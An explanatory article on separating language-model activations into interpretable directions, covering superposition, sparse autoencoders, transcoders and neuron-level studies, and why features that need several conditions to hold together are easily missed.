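# Separating a neural network's mixed activations into interpretable directions, and the problem of directions that fire only under a narrow combination of conditions

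## What mixed activations are and what makes a direction narrow

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, in which each number depends on many properties of the text and each property affects many numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, tries to undo this mixing by finding directions in the space of activations that each stand for one thing. Some directions respond to something broad, such as French text, and are easy to find. Others are narrow and respond only when several conditions hold together, such as the word "the" appearing in physics prose. A narrow direction can be real but active so rarely that nobody finds it.

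### Tokens, neurons and activation vectors

A language model reads text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the numbers for a "the" in a physics textbook can reflect that the text is about physics. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's numbers separately. It consists of neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, apply a simple nonlinear function, and output one number.

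An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. Each token therefore had an activation vector of 512 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

### Concepts as directions

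A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. Word embeddings, an older technique that assigns each word a list of numbers (a vector), strongly influenced the idea that a concept could be a direction. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

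A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction. On this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector x is a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of its feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. Only the last step, adding up the scaled directions, has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a model may need a complicated computation to establish that a passage is about physics, and can then record the answer by adding a single vector.

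It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are best described by directions, from a weaker one, in which only some are. They support the weaker version with the success of simple detectors that measure how far an activation vector points along a direction, and with experiments in which adding a direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour as expected. Against the strong version, they list representations that need nonlinear operations or several interacting groups of dimensions. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. This makes it worthwhile to search for directions, but doesn't guarantee that any particular rare concept has one.

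### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things, rather than to a single feature, is called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text.

A single concept can also be spread across many neurons. Bricken and colleagues identified a direction for Arabic script that had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of the 512 neurons. The neuron whose activity tracked this direction most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would have found almost no sign that the model represented Arabic script.

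The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three arrows of equal length, drawn on a flat sheet from the centre of a clock face towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, can represent Korean text, DNA sequences and chess notation. The sheet has only two dimensions, so the three arrows cannot all be perpendicular. If only the Korean feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation vector along each arrow gives 1 for Korean and −½ for the other two. If the network then turns negative numbers into zero, as the common ReLU function does, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' true strengths exactly.

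The readings become inaccurate when features are active together. If Korean and DNA are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to one pointing at 2 o'clock, and the reading for each is only ½. If all three features are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel out. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three tokens in 10,000. If each were active half the time, this would happen on half of all tokens and the scheme would be useless. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition appears as features become sparse, meaning that each is seldom active. For three features of equal importance and sparsity in two dimensions, the best arrangement is this equilateral triangle.

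With more dimensions, there is room for very many nearly perpendicular directions. The artificial test model in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that this is roughly as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss (the penalty for bad predictions) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two features, the model always gives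 two tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the mixed neuron even though there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

In late 2026, researchers challenged the evidence that individual neurons are mixed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a related model have only one group of computational functions, or one group that matters far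 more than the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

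These results weaken the claim that neurons are hopeless units of study, but they do less to remove the difficulty with rare directions. Cammarata's percentage depends on how far one counts weak activations, as the essay acknowledges, and a neuron with "one main job" may also have minor ones. The number of units to inspect also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

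### Two ways to store "the in physics"

A conjunction feature is one that is present only when several conditions hold together. An atomic feature is one that is not a combination of simpler features the model represents. To represent "the" in a physics text, a model could use a compositional code, which needs only atomic features and adds a direction for "the" to a direction for physics. It could instead use a local code, which has a separate direction for each pairing that matters, such as "the in physics" or "the in cookery". The directions in a local code are conjunction features.

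Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the difference between local and compositional codes with coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each pair, and a compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and each shape. But the local code lets a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape neurons can do this, because any choice of weights gives the two wanted pairs the same total as the two unwanted pairs.

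Bricken and colleagues found many learned directions like "the in physics" and apply the same reasoning to that example. Under a compositional code, the model's boost to a possible next word is the boost from "the" plus the boost from physics, with nothing extra for the pair. A separate direction for the pair can add an extra boost, which permits sharper predictions. They think models probably do use local codes to some extent.

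Researchers observe a model's features only indirectly, through latents. These are the units of a learned dictionary, the full set of directions that a decomposition method has found. The most common such method, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from few active latents. This training favors one latent for "the in physics" over two separate latents for "the" and physics, because it keeps fewer latents active. Such a latent can work even if the model has no conjunction feature. If "the" and physics have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1 when present, a unit that adds the two readings, subtracts 1 and discards negative results will be active only when both are present. So a latent that fires on a conjunction may reflect a conjunction feature in the model, or the method may have assembled it from atomic features.

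A successful detector can also lead us to infer a feature that doesn't exist. Olah notes that a detector for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up all the neurons for red things, although that code has no feature for red.

Local codes also suit superposition. Features that combine freely take more space to store, because the model has to keep every combination distinct, while features that rarely occur together can share space. "The in physics" and "the in cookery", for example, never occur on the same token, so a model could pack narrow conjunctions like these densely.

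### How quickly a conjunction becomes rare

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A latent that captured a feature perfectly would have a density equal to the feature's frequency. If the feature is a conjunction of conditions, that frequency drops fast as conditions are added.

Each added condition can sharply reduce the number of matching tokens, as these invented figures show. In a million tokens of text, suppose 5% are the word "the", or 50,000. If 0.5% of the text is about physics, and "the" is as common there as elsewhere, 250 of these are in physics text. If 1% of the text is inside questions, and questions are as common in physics as elsewhere, the fraction of tokens that meet all three conditions is 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000025, or 2.5 per million.

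The multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent, but in real text they are not. If half of the physics tokens came from exam papers and lay inside questions, the density would be 125 per million, fifty times higher. If the physics came from journal articles, where only one token in a thousand lies inside a question, the density would be 0.25 per million. The frequencies of the individual conditions are therefore not enough to calculate the density of their conjunction.

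In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, or 1,300 per million. One of their narrower latents, which responds to abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, fires on 0.02% of tokens, or 200 per million. The invented conjunction is eighty times rarer than this latent's activations. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, in which the conjunction would still occur about 20,000 times. They compared latents over samples of about 40 million tokens, in which it would occur about 100 times. If the conjunction included a fourth independent condition that holds 1% of the time, a latent might have about 200 examples to learn from but appear only about once in the sample a researcher uses to study it.

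### Three ways to lose a rare direction

A decomposition method can recover only the features a model represents, and models are also less likely to represent rare features. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions, and the five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the neighbouring directions moved toward its direction, and past a certain point the network stopped representing that feature.

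The dictionary may have no latent for a feature even when the model represents it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds have purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The paper attributes this to the rare examples giving the sparse autoencoder too little signal to learn a dedicated latent. That explanation is plausible, but this failure alone cannot show whether the image model represented purple underparts separately.

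The second possibility is that the latent exists but nobody notices it. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, and researchers usually study a sample or set aside the ones that are hardest to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues traced how latents for mathematics and physics divide into narrower ones, they left out those of ultralow density. This keeps the diagram readable, but a latent for a three-part conjunction could easily be among those they left out.

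Finally, a latent's label, the short description in ordinary language of what it responds to, may be too broad. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a latent that is active on the word "growing" in one passage. According to its machine-written label, the latent fires on verbs that concern the passage of time and apply to the first person. The human-written label leaves out this combination. The example shows how a label can omit a condition, although comparing the two labels does not establish that the machine-written one is correct.

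Using neurons instead of latents does not avoid this last problem. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A label that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly every time the neuron fired, but a researcher searching the labels for tornadoes would not find the neuron.

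## How activations are separated into directions

Researchers can collect an activation vector x for as many tokens as they like. To recover features from these vectors, they have to find both the directions d and the strengths f in the sum x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . With more directions than dimensions, many different sets of strengths can add up to the same x, so researchers need a further condition to choose among them. They usually use sparsity, which means preferring a set that comes close to x with few strengths above zero.

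Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic sparse coding algorithms, which typically search step by step for the best feature strengths for each input. They gave these up because sparse autoencoders scale more easily to billions of examples, and because they worried that the classic algorithms might be too strong. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), so a powerful search might extract features that the model's later layers could not detect. A sparse autoencoder computes in roughly the same way as an MLP layer, so the model can probably detect any feature that the autoencoder can detect.

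### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that converts a vector into another form and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the other form is a long list of latent activations, most of which are zero. Three formulas define it:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first formula, the encoder, starts by subtracting the constant offset b from the activation vector x. The matrix E has one row of weights for each of the m latents, and each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in the result. The encoder then adds each latent's constant from the list c, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. A negative constant acts as a threshold, because the latent fires only if its weighted sum is greater than the constant's absolute value.

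The second formula is the decoder. The matrix D has one column per latent, which is that latent's direction d. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds back the offset to get the rebuilt vector x̂.

Training minimizes the loss, which has two parts. The first is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction x̂. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The columns of D must have length one, because otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

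To get training data, Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages, took the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents for the same 512 neurons, using 8,192 vectors per step for a million steps. They found no single measure of whether a dictionary was good, and relied partly on inspecting the latents by hand.

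### Two features and three latents

A small example shows what this objective rewards. Suppose that activation vectors have only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The model writes 1 into x₁ when the token is "the" and writes into x₂ how strongly the text is about physics, from 0 to 1. This is a purely compositional code with two atomic features. Now give the autoencoder three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for physics and (0.71, 0.71) for "the in physics". With b at zero, the following encoder works:

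"the" = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

physics = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

"the in physics" = ReLU(1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1))

For a "the" in a text that is only half about physics, x = (1, 0.5), and the three latents are 0.5, 0 and 0.71. The decoder adds 0.5 × (1, 0) and 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (0.5, 0) + (0.5, 0.5), and gets exactly (1, 0.5). It also reconstructs the other inputs in the table exactly. The table's last two columns compare the sum of latent activations used in the L1 penalty with the same sum for a simpler dictionary, which has only the first two latents, equal to x₁ and x₂.

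| Token | x | "the" | physics | "the in physics" | Sum, three latents | Sum, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in a recipe | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "mass" in a physics text | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "the" in a half-physics text | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| "the" in a physics text | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all the activations, but the one with the conjunction latent has a lower sparsity penalty, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. The penalty therefore favors learning a latent for "the in physics", even though this model has no such feature. It also favors keeping the "the" latent inactive on physics texts, a fault known as absorption.

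Merging reduces the L1 penalty more as the number of conditions grows. If c perpendicular features of strength 1 occur together, the penalty is λc with separate latents and λ√c with a single merged latent. For three conditions, that is 3λ against 1.73λ. But the reduction applies only to tokens where all the conditions hold. For "the in physics" it is 0.59λ per matching token, and if 2.5 tokens in a million match, the average loss falls by only about 1.5 millionths of λ. A dictionary with no spare latents will do better by using the ones it has for something common.

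The encoder rows in this example differ from the decoder directions. The "the" latent writes along (1, 0) but reads x₁ − x₂, which keeps it from firing where the third latent fires instead. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained dictionaries. Three of their latents for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) had similar decoder directions, but their encoder weights differed more, which helped distinguish the three kinds of string. They therefore advise against forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights, which had been common practice in autoencoders.

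### One training step

Training finds such an encoder gradually. Suppose the three directions are already in place, but the encoder is still crude and computes 0.5x₁, 0.5x₂ and 0.25(x₁ + x₂). The next input is (1, 1), from a "the" in a physics text, and λ is 0.1. All three latents have activation 0.5. The rebuilt vector is (0.85, 0.85), about 0.15 too low in each coordinate. The squared error is 0.043 and the penalty is 0.15, so the loss is 0.193.

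The next step in training is to calculate how the loss would change if each latent were slightly more active. More activity raises the loss at a rate of λ and lowers it at a rate of twice the remaining error's component along the latent's direction. For "the" and for physics, the slope is 0.1 − 0.29 = −0.19. For "the in physics" it is 0.1 − 0.41 = −0.31, because the error lies exactly along that latent's diagonal direction. All three slopes are negative, so the latents should become more active, the conjunction latent most of all. Training uses the slopes to adjust the encoder's weights and constants slightly. With a step size of 0.1, the activations on this input become 0.56, 0.56 and 0.59. The rebuilt vector is now (0.98, 0.98), and the loss falls to 0.172.

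From here on, the error is too small to outweigh the penalty, and the activations begin to fall. The "the" and physics latents fall faster. If the input never changed, those two would reach zero and "the in physics" would settle at 1.36. In practice, other inputs, such as recipes containing "the", keep the "the" latent in use. A real training step also averages over thousands of vectors and adjusts the decoder directions, which are fixed in this calculation.

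A low loss doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct activations perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

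The conjunction latent's activation in the example settled at 1.36, although the input has length 1.41 along its direction. The L1 penalty causes this shrinkage. When a single feature of strength s is present, the activation with the lowest loss is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ at 0.1, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.95, and a feature of strength 0.04 gets zero. This formula does not depend on how often the feature occurs, so although the penalty suppresses weak activations, it shrinks a rare but strong conjunction no more than a common feature.

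Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty from the loss and using TopK, which keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. They found that TopK reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and that the gap widened with scale. TopK also removes small activations. When they described latents by simple token patterns, the patterns covered over 1.5 times as much of the TopK latents' activity as of the ReLU latents', and were only slightly less precise.

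Under TopK, whether a weak latent stays active depends on what else is in the token. If k is 32 and 40 features are present, TopK sets the eight weakest to zero, even if they are real. On a token with only ten features, the same weak latent would be kept, along with others that represent nothing. TopK also changes the pressure towards conjunctions. If k is 1, the two-latent dictionary can reconstruct only half of the vector (1, 1), so the conjunction latent is a large improvement. If k is 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so merging gains nothing. But real activation vectors contain many more features than k allows, so merging two of them usually frees a place for a third.

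Unlike TopK, BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. It pools the latent activations from a whole batch and keeps the largest ones. With 4,096 tokens and an average of 32 latents per token, it keeps the top 131,072, so a complicated token can have 60 while a simple one has five. After training, a fixed cut-off replaces the pooling, so the result for a token no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. A latent that fires strongly is kept even if it fires on only one token in the batch. A latent that is always weak is kept less often than under TopK, because it has to clear the same cut-off on every token, including tokens with few other strong latents.

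JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Activations below the threshold are set to zero, and those above it pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. The penalty usually counts the active latents instead of summing their activations. Representing a lone feature of strength s reduces the squared error by s², so using a latent for it lowers the loss only if s² is greater than λ. Counting also favors merging more than the L1 penalty does, because replacing two active latents with one cuts the count by 50%, while it cut the L1 penalty in the example by 29%.

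Separate thresholds help a latent that is weak but distinctive, because its threshold can be low without letting in noise on other latents. They help a rare latent less. The number of active latents doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so training has to estimate which way to move each threshold from the inputs whose activations fall close to it. A latent with only a few dozen such inputs will have a poorly placed threshold, so it may fire on texts that meet only some of its conditions or miss some that meet them all.

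### Latents that never fire

When a latent's weighted sum is below zero, ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in the latent's weights still gives zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so training changes the weights only when the latent is active. A latent that drifts to where no input activates it will stay there unless something else intervenes. Such latents are called dead, and without countermeasures they can make up most of a dictionary. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in their tests, and cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive.

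Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. They periodically checked for latents that had not fired for many training steps, and reset those latents' encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. This lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. It should also help with rare features, since the autoencoder rebuilds inputs badly when it has no latent for a feature they contain.

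Gao and colleagues use two other methods to reduce the number of dead latents. They initialize each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction, so the latent starts out detecting the same direction it writes. They also add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. In their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations, only 7% of the latents ended up dead.

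These figures depend on how long a latent must go without firing before it counts as dead. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 10 million tokens. A latent for the invented three-part conjunction, the word "the" in a question about physics, would fire about 25 times in that many tokens, so it would not count as dead. A fourth condition that holds 1% of the time would reduce the expected number of firings to 0.25. If the matching tokens are scattered at random, the latent would then have a 78% chance of not firing at all. The chance is higher in real text, because matching tokens tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them. If the latent did not fire, it would count as dead and resampling would overwrite it, even if it had captured the conjunction perfectly.

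Researchers train larger dictionaries on more data, but they don't increase the data in proportion to the number of latents, which limits how much it helps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a GPT-4 autoencoder until it stops improving grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the number of active latents per token stays the same, the average latent is then active on fewer than half as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would approach zero.

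A latent can also be useless even though it fires. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent in one of their dictionaries fired, they saw two peaks, one around one token in 100,000 and the other around one in ten million. Nearly all the latents in the first group were interpretable, but almost none in the second were. They suspect that the second group is an artefact of training, partly because many of its latents stop firing when training runs longer. In a replication published with their paper, more than half of the latents belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and 95% of them fired together on one input, so they were clearly not detecting thousands of separate rare conjunctions.

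Discarding every latent below a certain density could also discard real conjunctions, which can be just as rare. At 2.5 tokens per million, the three-part conjunction lies between the two humps, and the four-part version lies below both. The humps also overlap in large dictionaries with a strong penalty. Bricken and colleagues could still separate the two groups using each latent's encoder constant and how well its encoder and decoder weights line up. This is a better filter than density alone, but they tested it by the general look of each group and had no list of genuine rare features to check it against.

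### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector it is given, so it describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that tracing a latent back through an MLP is hard because a typical latent combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the trace has to account for all of them.

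A transcoder replaces this step. As nuppal (2026) puts it in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, it usually learns to reproduce the activations after an MLP from the activations before it. The formulas are those of the autoencoder, except that the target is the layer's output y instead of its input:

ŷ = D ReLU(Ex + c) + b

The encoder row of a transcoder latent shows which directions in the layer's input activate it, and its decoder column shows what it adds to the output. Transcoders are therefore well suited to studying conditions that the layer itself combines. Suppose "the" and physics arrive as separate directions, and the MLP adds an extra push towards words like "electron" only when both are present. An autoencoder on the input can describe that input fully with two atomic latents. An autoencoder on the output may find a latent for the extra push, but its encoder takes only the output, so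 it cannot show which inputs produced the push. The transcoder has to reproduce the push from the inputs, and no sum of a "the" latent and a physics latent can do that. It needs a latent that fires only when both are present, with positive encoder weights on both directions and a negative constant.

This gives a transcoder a better reason to learn conjunctions, but a merged latent still lowers the sparsity penalty even if the layer passes "the" and physics through without combining them, as in the two-dimensional example. Rare conjunctions also still contribute little to the average error. The map works only across an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens, so nuppal, who is replacing all of the small model GPT-2 with such units, needs one design for the part of attention that selects which tokens to read from, another for the part that carries the information, and a third for the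 MLPs.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and later ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a pair of such latents in which a narrow condition was easy to miss. Both respond to the word "green" and to contexts about the colour, both promote words related to green, and their strongest examples looked alike. Both also fired on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", but suppressing the second changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the first had no effect. They differed in the later latents they connect to. The second led to latents for naming colours, and the first led to latents for hexadecimal colour codes such as #6dbe5b. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the first latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). They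 could confirm that the first latent was about green in hexadecimal notation only after they had used its connections to choose the right question.

They then tested whether the connections help more generally, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, was asked to pick the latent in each group that affected the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 with only the strongest examples and 0.381 with the connections as well. This is an improvement, but still closer to random than to perfect. Ten groups is a small test, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

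A crosscoder rebuilds several activation vectors at once from a single set of latents. The vectors can come from different layers of a model, or from two versions of a model before and after further training. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each vector, so a feature that persists through ten layers can appear as one latent instead of ten. If a conjunction of conditions first arises in layer 5, its latent should have decoder directions close to zero for layers 1 to 4. This indicates where the model combines the conditions. The crosscoder does not show how the model combines them, because it learns to rebuild the activations and not how each layer's activations are computed from the previous layer's.

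### Neurons as the unit

All these methods train a second network and study its units. The alternative is to study the model's own neurons, and the evidence for doing so became much stronger during 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a grammatical task. Given an opening such as "The athlete that the managers", Llama 3.1 8B has to score the verb form that agrees with the subject, here "like", higher than "likes". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this difference in scores. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and measured how much of the difference remained. They also tested the effect of removing only the circuit.

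About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, so circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had favored the latents. Arora and colleagues attribute this to measuring the MLP's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons together, and to the method used to estimate each neuron's influence. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better estimation method closed the remaining gap.

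They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The answer depends on both the state and the request for a capital, and separate groups of neurons represent the parts of this conjunction.

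Finding such a circuit starts from prompts that produce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, which is very common in English, and had 300 training pairs for each of four sentence patterns. Someone who already suspects a rare conjunction can write prompts for it and trace the neurons in the same way. The result gives little guidance on how to discover a conjunction that nobody has thought of, which a dictionary is supposed to help with.

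Cammarata's evidence concerns what individual neurons respond to. Cammarata reports that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay attributes most of the apparent mixing to how neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also trained image models of different sizes and found that a small model has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

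If language models behave in the same way, a narrow conjunction would often have no neuron of its own. It would be a secondary, possibly weak, feature of a broader neuron, so even an accurate count of neurons with one main function could leave it out.

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of weak activations. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers (MLPs that the model uses selectively) on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that most weak activations matter little for ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about rare conjunctions, because they barely affect the average loss. Suppose that switching off these activations ruined the model's predictions after the three-part conjunction and added 5 to the loss on each of those tokens. At 2.5 tokens per million, the average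 loss would rise by 0.0000125. If the original loss was around 2, this is several thousand times smaller than the rise that they measured and considered modest.

Their descriptions of neurons have a similar limitation. A judge model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that fires on "the" only in physics text, random text would contain almost no physics, so a judge given only the physics condition would score well. A harder test would use passages that meet only one of the two conditions.

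Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap found that this vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent something related to the fact. A neuron that fires both on "the in physics" and in an unrelated context adds the same direction both times. Any extra vector specific to a rare combination must therefore come from a neuron that happens to add it, or from several whose contributions sum to it. In the second case, each neuron may be easy to interpret while the conjunction is visible only in the pattern across them. This is possible even though Shone and Dunlap put the share of neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once at 1% or less, because that figure concerns single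 neurons and comes from a sample in which very rare combinations would hardly appear.

Neurons are still a strong practical choice, mainly because they need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also avoid one fault of dictionaries, whose sparsity penalty can merge "the" and physics into one direction that fires only when both are present. If a researcher finds a neuron that fires only on that combination, they can be sure that it is part of the model rather than a product of the penalty.

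### Decomposing the weights

Another method splits the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it transforms its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. The method builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which worked on toy models with known mechanisms. A helper network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token, and training keeps that number small. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the model's output unchanged, and the method searches for the combinations that change it most. This requirement discourages invented conjunctions. If the model handles "the" and physics separately, a single "the in physics" piece could replace the two separate pieces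 on tokens where both apply, and those two would count as unneeded. But the test would also switch them back on, and the output would then be too large. In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needs 205. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their available latents.

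This is the most direct attempt so far to separate conjunctions that the model computes from those that the method creates, but it is less informative about the rarest ones. The count of 6,500 to 7,000 includes only pieces that are active at least once per million tokens, so it would miss a piece for a conjunction that occurs once in four million. The loss penalises frequent use, which should favour narrow pieces, yet Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces still did two unrelated jobs. The method also only partly guarantees that pieces can be removed without harm. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (zero means identical), and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but without it, some pieces could pass the test in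 training and not match anything the model does.

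## Context-specific latents seen as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues gave the first detailed account of narrow latents, based on dictionaries they trained on their 512-neuron model. They kept the sparsity penalty fixed and increased the number of latents from 512 to 131,072. As the dictionaries grew, groups of narrower latents replaced many of the broad ones. The researchers called this feature splitting. Many of the new latents were token-in-context latents, which respond to one token in one kind of text, such as "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". The team had not expected to find this in such a small model.

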